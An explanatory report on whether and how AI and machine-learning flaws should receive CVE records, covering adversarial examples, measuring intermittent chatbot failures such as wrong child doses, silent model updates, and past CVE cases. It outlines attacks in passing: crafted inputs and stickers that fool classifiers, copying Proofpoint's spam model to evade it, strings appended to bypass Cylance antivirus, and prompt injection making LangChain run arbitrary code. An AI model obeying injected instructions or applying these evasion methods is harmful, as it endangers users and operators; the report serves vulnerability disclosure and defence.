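A CVE ID has to be attached to a product, and Spring and colleagues considered two candidates. One was the learning algorithm, the mathematical procedure that developers use to train models. The other was the "model object", the file of weights that one round of training produces. Thousands of models can come from one algorithm and share its weaknesses.

The thought experiment used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, as its example of an algorithm. Training starts with arbitrary weights. The software measures how wrong the model's answers are on some examples, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

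An attacker can apply the same calculation to the input, keeping the weights fixed and nudging each pixel of a picture in whichever direction makes a chosen wrong answer more likely. These tiny changes add up. If a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction moves the total by 10.

Spring and colleagues illustrated a flaw in the model object with a T-shirt on which other researchers had printed a pattern. The pattern stopped two well-known object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from detecting the person wearing it. Anyone could download versions of both detectors already trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Spring and colleagues gave this flaw an imaginary identifier, "CVE-tee".

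| | Flaw in the algorithm | Flaw in a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Gradient descent | The detectors that miss the T-shirt's wearer |
| CVE IDs | One for the method | One per model, or per group of very similar models |
| Whom to notify first | Unclear, because nobody owns the method | Whoever published the model file |
| Who else needs to know | Everyone running a model trained this way | Everyone running that model or one derived from it |
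| Advice to users | General precautions | Steps against a particular attack |

Assigning CVE IDs to models could require several orders of magnitude more IDs than assigning them to algorithms. For instance, programmers had rebuilt Faster R-CNN in several software frameworks, and someone would have to decide which of those models were similar enough to share an identifier. Even CVE-tee seems to count as two flaws under the "independently fixable" test, since the detectors have different designs and maintainers.

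### VU#425163, a record for a whole method

CERT/CC had already tried to catalogue a flaw in an algorithm in March 2020, when it published vulnerability note VU#425163. According to the note, an attacker who can influence the input to a classifier trained by gradient descent can make the classifier give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. The note has one of CERT/CC's own VU numbers but no CVE ID. Three of its four authors also worked on the thought experiment.

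By the note's formal definition, if a neural network gives the input x the label y, an attacker can find another input, x′, that differs from x by less than some "arbitrary" amount ε and gets a different label, y′. This claim is too strong if it means that ε can be as small as the attacker likes. A standard network's scores change continuously with its input, so when y leads by a clear margin, some changes are too small to change the label. Research supports the weaker claim that changes too small for people to notice are often enough.

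The definition also omits attackers who make large changes. Spring and colleagues pointed out that researchers favour small changes partly because these are easier to analyse, whereas a real attacker who can write to a file can usually change all of it. Some of the note's own examples are plainly visible. Eyeglass frames can make facial recognition mistake the wearer for someone else, and in a 2019 test on a closed course, stickers on the road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

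Someone who runs an image classifier could use the note to consider whether strangers can influence its input and what would happen if they fooled it. CERT/CC recommended testing models with free libraries of known attacks and adding manipulated examples to the training data, which makes attacks much harder but not impossible. CERT/CC also advised surrounding the model with other protections, as with any software, and warned that several proposed defences fail once the attacker knows about them.

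The note is much less useful for finding and repairing affected systems. It lists no products or versions and leaves the severity fields blank, and CERT/CC notified no suppliers. A hospital could search its inventory for Log4j, but it would struggle to identify affected models because few suppliers disclose how they trained them. There was also no patch to install, as CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution.

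### Whether the flaw deserved a CVE ID

Spring and colleagues tested VU#425163 against the CNA rules of the time. The simplest way for a flaw to qualify for a CVE ID was for the product's owner to accept it. MD5 already had a CVE ID, and a standards body maintains its specification, but gradient descent has no such owner.

The paper had more success with the idea of a violated security policy, and suggested treating an acceptable error rate as the policy. Suppose a carmaker accepts that a camera will miss one stop sign in 10,000. This figure assumes ordinary signs. An attacker who finds the right sticker may be able to make the camera miss a sign nearly every time, which breaks the policy without any change to the model.

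As in the current rules, the number of CVE IDs to assign depended on whether a secure way to use the technology existed. Spring and colleagues compared gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions. Floating-point arithmetic causes known errors, but programmers know how to avoid them, so each product that gets it wrong should have its own ID. Because nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules called for a single CVE ID.

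Assessing whole products would change the count, as it would for prompt injection, because a company can use an insecurely trained model fairly safely by keeping attackers away from its input.

Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts did not want a CVE ID. They thought the problem belonged in CWE, the catalogue of kinds of weakness, which already had an entry for recognition systems that handle manipulated input badly. One concern was that many organisations require staff to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly. A US government agency, for example, could have been obliged to fix gradient descent, because government security rules that call for patching "known" vulnerabilities are usually understood to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE IDs.

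Spring and colleagues did not settle the matter, but the case for CWE seems stronger. The problem has no owner, no affected versions and no fix. Gradient descent may not even be the cause, since researchers have also fooled classifiers that do not use it, such as decision trees.

### From discovery to response

The rest of the thought experiment follows a flaw through the six stages of vulnerability management set out by FIRST, an international association of security response teams.

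Discovery would change least, because the researchers who had published more than 1,900 papers on fooling models since 2014 would start to count as vulnerability finders. Flaws that developers fixed before release would still get no number. Models that existed only briefly during training might not need one either, whereas the YOLOv2 files had been available since 2016. But every model then in existence was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every machine-learning product would carry an open CVE ID from the day it went on sale. Spring and colleagues thought this could usefully encourage caution, but buyers might equally learn to ignore a warning that applied to everything.

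The analysts who decide how urgent incoming reports are would need to learn about machine learning, and Spring and colleagues suggested a specialised response team like those for industrial control systems. Severity scoring was harder, because CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case and an algorithm can be used in almost anything. For gradient descent, the researchers took the worst case to be a remote attack that makes a car crash, which scores 10.0, the same as Log4Shell. If the same flaw only makes a photo app label a few cats as dogs, the CVSS formula gives 5.3. Spring and colleagues attributed this problem to CVSS, which also fitted medical devices and robots poorly, and preferred a method that lets each organisation set priorities for its own situation.

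Analysis involves finding the cause, developing countermeasures and checking whether an organisation has the flawed component. That check would require someone to build inventories of algorithms and models, and suppliers might refuse to contribute, claiming that their choice of algorithm was a trade secret. CISA's *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* later called for software inventories to include AI models and the data they depend on, and for AI engineers to adopt identifiers like CVE IDs.

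Researchers were still looking for the causes, and Spring and colleagues knew of no public guidance on isolating a vulnerable algorithm from attackers. Countermeasures were easier to think about for a specific model. For example, a site worried about the T-shirt could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one.

Coordination means getting the finder, the supplier and everyone else affected to share what they know. Spring and colleagues expected confusion, because researchers would wonder why a problem they had discussed for years suddenly needed a number, and nobody had a list of the products to warn about. Researchers might also stop sharing their models if they saw a CVE ID as a black mark. Spring and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by medical device makers, who had gradually learned to work with security teams, and by OpenAI's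 decision to release its GPT-2 language model in stages over six months.

Spring and colleagues were most confident that security and machine-learning researchers would clash over disclosure. They considered this almost certain but would not predict how the conflict would end. Security researchers usually give a supplier time to prepare a fix before they publish, while machine-learning researchers tended to publish without warning anyone.

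CVE IDs could turn out to be useless for responding to vulnerabilities. Security teams find most vulnerable systems with scanners that match product versions to CVE IDs, and a scanner would probably be unable to tell how a supplier had trained a model. Staff would have to annotate their inventories by hand, or no one would connect the IDs to running systems. Even if staff found the affected systems, they might have no patch to install. They could still limit what each system was allowed to do, or decide that the system was not worth the risk.

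Spring and colleagues called the changes "simultaneously minor and revolutionary". The rules could stay as they were, and even assigning CVE IDs to models would add at most several hundred a year to the roughly 20,000 that CNAs already assigned. But many of those IDs would stay open indefinitely. They made no firm recommendation on whether to assign them, but thought the two communities should build the connections that such a system would need.

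### How the predictions turned out

CERT/CC has since gained experience with real AI cases. In March 2024, *CVD for AI/ML* (Householder, 2024) proposed adding material on AI to CERT/CC's guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The material would build on the 2020 paper, which Householder had co-written. Householder later pointed to a CERT/CC white paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, as a source for it.

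CERT/CC's later guidance, *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, supports several of the predictions. It describes vulnerability databases as heavily biased towards traditional computing, which limits what scanners can find, and predicts that the gap will last for some time. It also reports that people who work on AI have no settled expectations about disclosure, and that what "fixing" a vulnerability means for them is not always clear. This is weaker evidence than a count of AI cases would be, because the list of challenges began as a study of internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and CERT/CC extended it to AI later.

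In the same guidance, CERT/CC puts more blame on suppliers than Spring and colleagues did in the thought experiment, where they worried mainly about academics unfamiliar with the language of security. CERT/CC found that many new suppliers, in AI and elsewhere, were not ready to receive reports from outsiders. It compared their reactions to the stages of grief.

The 2020 paper imagined a specialised response team for the open-source machine-learning community. Within about three years, in November 2023, Carnegie Mellon University set up the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which takes reports of attacks on AI systems and of vulnerabilities in them. AISIRT's remit is broader than that of the imagined team, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024), it includes research into how to respond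 to AI incidents. AISIRT's creation is hardly independent confirmation of the paper's idea, since the team belongs to the institute that employed all four authors.

Coordination has improved too. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a connection between FLARE-AI, a service for reporting AI flaws, and the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review reports that arrive this way and, where warranted, contact the affected developers and suppliers. They still must identify which products contain the flawed model.

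The prediction that the CVE rules could stay unchanged was correct only in a narrow sense. The program has never needed a special definition of an AI vulnerability, but its working group found the general rules unclear enough that it started writing a playbook. The estimate of several hundred IDs a year remains untested because CNAs have not adopted a policy of assigning an ID to every model that an attacker can fool.

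Spring and colleagues described the algorithm and the trained model as two of the more extreme places to attach a CVE ID. They left others, such as the training data, for later work. The working group has since emphasized the application built around the model.

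## What measurement shows about failures that occur only some of the time

Security staff normally want to know whether anyone has reproduced a flaw, which versions it affects and whether an update has fixed it. For Log4Shell, these questions had definite answers. The wrong-dose chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose for a child in a few runs out of a hundred, so the answers depend on how often it fails and how many times someone has tested it.

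### What a failure rate depends on

A failure rate applies to a particular combination of model version, inputs, sampling settings (such as temperature), surrounding system and judge. The surrounding system includes any standing instructions, filters and documents that the developer adds to the user's question. The judge decides which outputs count as failures, and may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model.

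If everything except the input stays fixed, each input x has its own probability of failure, p(x). The failure rate for n inputs is the average of these probabilities, (p(x₁) + … + p(xₙ))/n. An average of 2 percent could mean that every wording of the dose question fails in 2 runs out of 100, or that one wording in fifty fails every time. The second problem is much easier to reproduce if the report includes the wording that fails.

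In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the dose report. They collected 230 questions about adult doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit, and asked eight models each question five times. Two people had marked every question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" using the dosing rules on the drugs' labels. Going by each model's most common answer to each question, the models wrongly approved between 14.0 and 60.5 percent of the forbidden doses. Most of the eight models were small or old, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current ones.

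The rate also changed when the researchers altered only the text around the question. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4-mini approved 22.8 percent of forbidden doses. When the prompt also told it to check the drug's strength, earlier doses, timing and missing information, it approved none, but its accuracy fell from 62.2 to 30.9 percent, apparently because the model called far too many questions ambiguous. When the researchers instead supplied a sheet of facts about the drugs, it approved 28.9 percent of forbidden doses. A record that named only GPT-5.4-mini would omit the prompt text, which can move the failure rate from 29 percent to zero.

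A model's behavior can also vary with how it is accessed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's ordinary chat page with its programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach the model. The researchers simulated a user holding 20-turn conversations on subjects such as conspiracy theories. ChatGPT-4o suggested seeking help 40 times as often on the chat page as through the API, although OpenAI presents the two as the same model or nearly the same.

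Errors in a test can have a similar effect. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected mistakes in a two-year-old test of office tasks and scored the same GPT-4 model on both versions. The model got 49 percent on the old version and 57 percent on the corrected one.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the person who found the wrong dose asked the chatbot the same question 100 times and got the bad answer twice. The best estimate of the failure rate is 2 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. If the true rate were 7 percent, the same test would still produce two or fewer failures about one time in forty.

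The chatbot's developer now tries to reproduce the failure by asking the same question 20 times. If the true failure rate is 2 percent, there is a 67 percent chance that none of the 20 answers will show the failure. The developer might then conclude in good faith that no vulnerability exists, and the finder would have to open a dispute. A result of "not reproduced" is hard to interpret unless the developer says how many times it asked the question.

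The list of affected versions has the same problem. Suppose an older version of the chatbot completes 300 runs without a failure. Its failure rate could still be near 1 percent, because a system that fails in 1 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 in a row. The test therefore doesn't justify listing that version as "unaffected."

"Fixed" is harder still. Suppose an update halves the rate from 2 to 1 percent. Testers might want an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, while accepting a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of runs per version is

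(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] / (0.02 − 0.01)²,

which comes to about 2,300.

A better update might bring the rate down to 0.1 percent. Testers who then did 1,000 independent runs would have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Whether the fix worked depends on the rate the developer promised, though someone could post a single failure online as proof that it did not. At 0.1 percent, a chatbot that answers a million such questions a month would still give about a thousand wrong doses a month.

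| Claim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| See a 2% failure at least once, with 95% probability | 149 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence | 299 without a failure |
| Show that the rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence | 2,995 without a failure |
| Tell a 2% rate from a 1% rate | About 2,300 per version |

These calculations assume that runs are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes the same assumption to calculate how often an AI agent succeeds several times in a row, but warns that real runs often violate it. For example, all the runs in one afternoon may use the same temporary configuration of the model. A thousand such runs would give a precise failure rate for that afternoon but would be weak evidence of the rate the following week.

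Running a test many times is fairly easy. Kousar and colleagues collected 36,800 answers for their study. Keeping the other conditions fixed is harder, and so is getting two organisations to agree on what those conditions should be.

### Identical requests, different answers

In the dosing study, 80.5 to 93.6 percent of runs matched the model's most common answer to the question, depending on the model. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent but was right only 54.8 percent of the time. A consistent error is bad for the patient, but it is the easiest kind to record because anyone can see it on the first try.

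*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found the same variation in a more realistic task, in which an AI system reviewed each patient's medication ten times from identical information. The reviews were highly consistent (a standard deviation in score below 0.1) for only 27 of 190 patients. Another model scored the reviews, but its own scoring varied only about a fifth as much, so most of the variation came from the system under test.

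A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the temperature set to zero. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), researchers used that setting and asked four models 13 times each to find the faulty lines in Java programs. The answers differed between runs for 42 to 87 percent of the programs, depending on the model and the collection of programs.

Much of this remaining variation comes from the way servers group requests. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one request to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. When the lab changed the calculations so that grouping no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. Such settings can cut a server's throughput by about a third, and commercial services do not guarantee them. A model's operator can therefore make a failure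 repeatable for one exact input, but an outside researcher usually can't.

A model's score on a whole test can still vary from run to run. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations, and ran the same test three times. GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7. If its developer had released an update between the first two runs, the update would have seemed to raise the score by 8.5 points.

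### The same question in other words

Patients do not all phrase a question the way the finder did. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rewording a question without changing its meaning. They took questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, and had a model reword each one several times. Automatic checks discarded rewordings that were too similar to the original or that changed its meaning. People who inspected about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed in 92 to 98 percent of cases that both versions had exactly the same meaning.

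Rewording the questions typically changed the 13 models' overall accuracy by no more than 5 points. But for up to 23 percent of the questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. Up to 47 percent of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting results. Most of this variation didn't show up in the overall score because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

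Some of these changes were less serious than they sound. On one factual test, GPT-3.5 got 9.1 percent of the original questions right, and 6.8 percent when each question was given its most common grade. Changes between right and not right could therefore explain a mismatch of at most 15.9 percent. The researchers measured 21.8 percent, so the rest must have been changes between a wrong answer and no answer. They attributed the differences to wording because they had turned off random sampling, but hosted models can vary a little even then.

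*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier research came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when a model expressed them differently. Scores varied much less between prompts when another language model judged the answers. Rigid scoring probably explains less of Faghih and colleagues' result, because they graded factual answers with a rubric and treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number. However, all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be more consistent.

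A numbered record therefore needs the finder's exact prompt, but that prompt is not enough, because a developer could make the model respond safely to it without changing how the model responds to a dozen equivalent ones. It would be more useful to publish a set of questions that represents what parents ask, and to keep another set private so that the developer cannot train the model on the test.

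### When the judge is wrong

Researchers often use a language model to judge all these answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two such judges, asked to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, agreed on 22. Their kappa was 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

When failures are rare, the percentage of answers on which judges agree can be very misleading. If two judges each flag a random 2 percent of answers, they agree on about 96 percent, because both accept nearly everything. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern in real safety judgements, where judges mostly gave the same common label, such as "safe", so their raw agreement looked much better than their agreement beyond chance.

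A small error rate in the judge can also hide a successful fix. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of wrong doses but also flags 1 percent of correct ones. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 2 percent will appear to fail in 2.8 percent of runs. If an update reduces the true rate to 0.1 percent, the apparent rate falls only to 1.1 percent. More than nine in ten of the remaining flags are false, so someone would have to check the flagged answers by hand.

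Judges are models too, so their verdicts can change with wording and updates. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges gave inconsistent verdicts when researchers reworded their instructions. Some rewordings may have slightly changed the meaning, since human annotators rated the versions only 76 out of 100 for equivalence. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that grade essays and found that agreement with the reference grades clearly changed in four. Agreement rose when Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell with Sonnet 4.6. A chatbot that hasn't changed can therefore seem to improve if the tester's judge is updated between two measurements.

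Wrong doses are easier to identify than many failures because people can look up the limits. The two annotators in the dosing study agreed on 222 of 230 questions. In the ChatGPT audit, two people graded behaviours such as flattery and escalation in each turn of a conversation, and their grades correlated at only 0.41. A public record of that sort of failure would need to define it more precisely before anyone could tell whether a second tester had reproduced it.

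### When the model behind a name changes

The best-known early measurement of changing models is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). GPT-4 correctly told prime numbers from composite ones 84 percent of the time in its March 2023 version, but only 51 percent in its June version. Ordinary variation does not explain such a drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions again, its answers differed in only 2.8 and 7.0 percent of cases.

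A record could at least have distinguished those two versions by name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) studied a harder case, a model with a fixed, dated name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. In September 2025 and again a year later, the model received the same 5,400 requests, byte for byte, to decide how much to invest in a startup. Only the founder's name and university varied between requests. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the effect was about four fifths as large the second time. Facchini could not identify the cause, and the only evidence of which model answered in 2025 is the code that sent the requests. Three other models in the first audit were no longer available in the same way a year later.

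Detecting a change in a hosted model can be cheap. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted versions of models from 10 providers. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first fragments of its answer, not just the fragment it picked. These probabilities fluctuate slightly around an average, so a large, lasting jump suggests that the provider has changed the model, the software or the hardware. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

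In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year of monitoring. They had no independent confirmation, as two providers refused to give details and two did not reply. Thirty-four of the changes affected open models, whose published weights might lead customers to expect stability. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services, but the monitoring ended well before Facchini's second audit, so the two results do not conflict.

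A model can change without affecting the failure in question. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers questioned Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 29 days. On six of those days, it gave a different training cutoff date and wrote differently, which suggests that another model or configuration was answering under the same name, but its scores for the presidents' actions hardly changed.

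The ChatGPT audit reported that GPT-5, tested through the API, showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in long conversations in August 2025, but more helpful than harmful behaviour in October. Another group ran the August test, so differences in procedure may explain part of the change. The two tests may also have used different versions of the model, because OpenAI could update it without changing its API name.

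Testers can also make the reverse mistake and take noise for an update. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, most of them daily, on about 100 everyday questions and saw the rankings change from day to day. They suggest that models may improve and degrade after release. But chance could also reorder models with close scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73 and 72 percent, and a model that guessed on ten borderline questions would typically gain or lose about 1.6 points a day by chance. The researchers would need to ask each question several times a day to distinguish chance from real changes in the models.

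An update can also improve a model's answers to some questions and worsen its answers to others. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found changes in both directions. An update to a small Llama model reliably changed its results on 21 percent of test questions, and an update to a small Qwen model did so on 28 percent. Testers who asked each question only once would have missed 42 percent of these changes. Even an update that really fixes the answer about the children's dose could therefore break the answer about adults, so a tester has to check more than the questions in the original report.

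Customers have little control over any of this. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts hosted models with ordinary software libraries, whose users normally choose when to adopt a new version and can test it first. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers. All offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but none let outsiders verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

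Abraham and Bucknall also found a partial solution in use at the hosting company Replicate, which identifies each version by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the files are the same. A record that used such hashes could identify the affected model about as precisely as the Log4j record identified version 2.14.1. Other providers could do something similar, but the hash would also have to cover the instructions and filters around the model.

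### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

Some failures are too rare to show up in a few thousand runs but common enough to happen every day in a product with millions of users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small samples. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs and one that fails once in a billion will usually both succeed when run once, so counting failures doesn't show the difference between them. The researchers instead estimated each prompt's probability of failure, either by running it many times or by using the model's output probabilities.

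The researchers converted each prompt's failure probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as failure becomes more likely. Under fairly general statistical conditions, the highest score expected among n prompts grows linearly with log n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extended it to larger values of n. They could then estimate the chance of at least one failure when each prompt runs once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

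In one set of tests, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses estimates from part of a collection of reworded prompts to model the risk in the rest.

For the dose report, such a forecast could show a developer that a clean test of 900 questions is not enough to rule out the failure. It could not establish whether an update had halved the failure rate, because an error of a factor of ten would hide the difference. The forecast also depends on future users asking the same kinds of question as the testers. A chatbot tested on questions about adults might get many more about children after a hospital recommends it to parents.

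### Race conditions and Rowhammer

Intermittent failure does not by itself rule out a CVE number. For years, the CVE program has assigned numbers to many ordinary vulnerabilities whose exploits succeed only some of the time.

Race conditions are the most common example. In these flaws, the result depends on the order in which two operations finish. Dirty COW, CVE-2016-5195, was a race condition in Linux that let ordinary users change files they were only allowed to read. The attacker tried to write to a private copy of a file while also discarding that copy. If the discard came at the wrong moment, the system wrote to the original instead. Most attempts failed, so attack programs repeated them many times.

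Rowhammer is even closer to a model's behaviour because it depends on physical chance. Rapidly reading one row of cells in a memory chip many thousands of times can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Some chips are more vulnerable than others, and any given attempt may flip nothing.

CVE-2015-0565 covers Google's Native Client, not this weakness in memory chips generally. Native Client ran downloaded programs inside the browser and limited what they could do, but it allowed them to use CLFLUSH, an instruction that removes data from the processor's fast temporary memory. The attacker needs this because it makes the next read go to the main memory chip. Google changed Native Client to reject programs containing that instruction.

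In both cases, the flaw is always there, even though an attack succeeds only some of the time. Linux developers could identify the steps between which the discard had to happen, and their patch made the system keep track of whether it had already made the private copy. Google could test whether Native Client refused to run a program containing CLFLUSH. Neither check required estimating how often attacks still succeeded. The Native Client fix did not repair the memory chips, and researchers later found ways to hammer memory without CLFLUSH, but it closed the route that the record described.

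An AI application can have this kind of flaw. The email assistant's maker can test whether an approval step for new addresses works, even if the model still follows hidden instructions in 5 percent of runs, much as the memory chips still flip bits.

Doing the same for the dose chatbot is harder. Kousar and colleagues wrote a conventional program that extracted the drug, amount and timing from each question and applied fixed rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 34.2 percent of those right. A developer could more easily block any answer recommending a single dose above the legal maximum, which would stop some tenfold errors. But ten times the right dose for a small child may be an ordinary dose for an adult, so the program would also need information about the patient.

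### Looking for the fault inside the model

Researchers might still find the fault in the model itself. Interpretability research tries to identify which parts of a model's calculations produce a particular behaviour. If researchers could find the part that multiplies children's doses by ten, the failure would be much more like Dirty COW, which was traced to a specific flaw in the Linux kernel's code.

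Researchers have had some success explaining individual behaviours. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced why one of the company's Claude models sometimes invented facts about people. By default, a group of internal signals produced an "I don't know" response. Signals for a familiar name suppressed this response, even when the model had little information about the person, and it then gave invented details. The researchers could produce the same error by changing those signals directly, which is good evidence that the signals cause it.

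At the time, however, the researchers said their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The tools have probably improved since then. For a CVE-style record, researchers would also need to show that the same mechanism causes the failure across different wordings, and that no other mechanism produces the same wrong dose.

Reading a model's answers is not enough to establish what went wrong. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), independent raters did not reproduce the assignment of individual failures to a category called "collapse". *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked at how a model produced its answers for signs of which ones an update would break, and found none that worked for every update.

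Even a correct explanation would not necessarily provide a fix that someone can check the way Google could check Native Client. The same weights contribute to many behaviours, so a change that removes one cause of wrong doses may create another or damage correct answers elsewhere. Until researchers can rule that out by examining the model's internals, the developer has to rerun the dose questions and count the failures.

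## Which AI problems have received CVE numbers

CNAs have published CVE Records for AI products, including a spam filter, programming tools and office assistants, since at least 2020, without waiting for researchers to explain what goes wrong inside a model. Each record in the table lists an application or toolkit built around a model as the affected product, rather than a set of weights. None of the records includes a failure rate.

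| CVE ID | Published | Affected product | Versions in the record | What counted as the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-20634 | March 2020 | Proofpoint Email Protection, a mail filter | Through 8 September 2019 | New settings on the customer's side |
| CVE-2023-29374 | April 2023 | LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications | Through 0.0.131 | Version 0.0.142 |
| CVE-2024-3303 | February 2025 | GitLab, a code-hosting product | Three ranges, the earliest starting at 16.0 | Versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 |
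| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant | None | A change to Microsoft's own service |
| CVE-2025-36730 | October 2025 | Windsurf, an AI programming tool | 1.10.7 | None listed |
| CVE-2026-26129 | May 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat | None | A change to Microsoft's own service |

### Two machine-learning filters and one CVE number

Proofpoint's email filter used a machine-learning model to score incoming messages for spam and wrote details of the score into their headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an attacker who collected these scores could build a copy of the model, study it, and write malicious emails that the real filter would score favourably. The vulnerability's severity score is only 3.7 out of 10 because it reflects just a small loss of confidentiality, not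 the malicious email that might get through.

This view of the flaw would also help it qualify under today's rules. A filter that misses some bad email does not have a vulnerability for that reason alone (rule 4.1.6), but showing its scores to strangers is a separate, fixable fault. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommended a setting that stops mail to non-existent addresses from bouncing back with the scores attached. Customers could also remove the header, and neither step changed the model.

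Proofpoint thought the danger was small because it updated its spam rules every five minutes, most customers also used a newer scoring engine that adapted to each recipient, and the leaked score was an intermediate one that did not block spam directly. But it accepted that every version of Email Protection was affected. The date in MITRE's record, 8 September 2019, appears to be the last day of the conference where the researchers presented their work, not the date of a repair. The record's vendor, product and version fields all contain "n/a", so a scanner that relies on them cannot identify the product, although a person can tell from the description.

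Eight months before that record appeared, a similar problem with much worse effects got no CVE ID. Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that simple additions to malicious files made the software accept most of them. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85 percent on malicious files, and 50 percent in Cylance's internal tests. It does not describe either set of files or explain why the rates differ. CERT/CC considered the attack easy at either rate.

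BlackBerry (2019) replied that the technique got past only one component of the product, and only in certain circumstances. Its engineers added tampering checks to the parser, which extracts the file features that the model scores. They also altered the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance told CERT/CC that its patch "fully remediated" the vulnerability. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder, but thought attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. It based this view on experience with image classifiers and knew of no public evidence on whether files were different. Any copy of the software that had connected to Cylance's servers since 21 July should have installed the patch automatically.

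BlackBerry also described AI models as "living models" that need periodic retraining. A weakness marked "fixed" in a model is therefore less likely to stay fixed than one in ordinary software, because retraining could bring it back even if nobody changes the repaired code.

CERT/CC gave the Cylance flaw one of its own VU numbers but entered "None" under CVE IDs, without giving a reason. All antivirus software misses some files, which may have counted against assigning a CVE ID. But a model's overreliance on particular strings looks like the kind of specific implementation fault that rule 4.1.6 now treats as an exception. Severity can't explain why the two cases were treated differently, since the filter had the milder problem and got a CVE ID.

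### Prompt injection in applications

LangChain's LLMMathChain component answered arithmetic questions by having a language model write a short Python program, then running it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an attacker could use prompt injection to make the component run arbitrary code. LangChain's developers replaced the Python interpreter with a library that evaluates only mathematical expressions. An attacker may still be able to fool the model, but the component no longer runs the model's output as a general program. Testers can check that restriction without measuring how often prompt injection succeeds.

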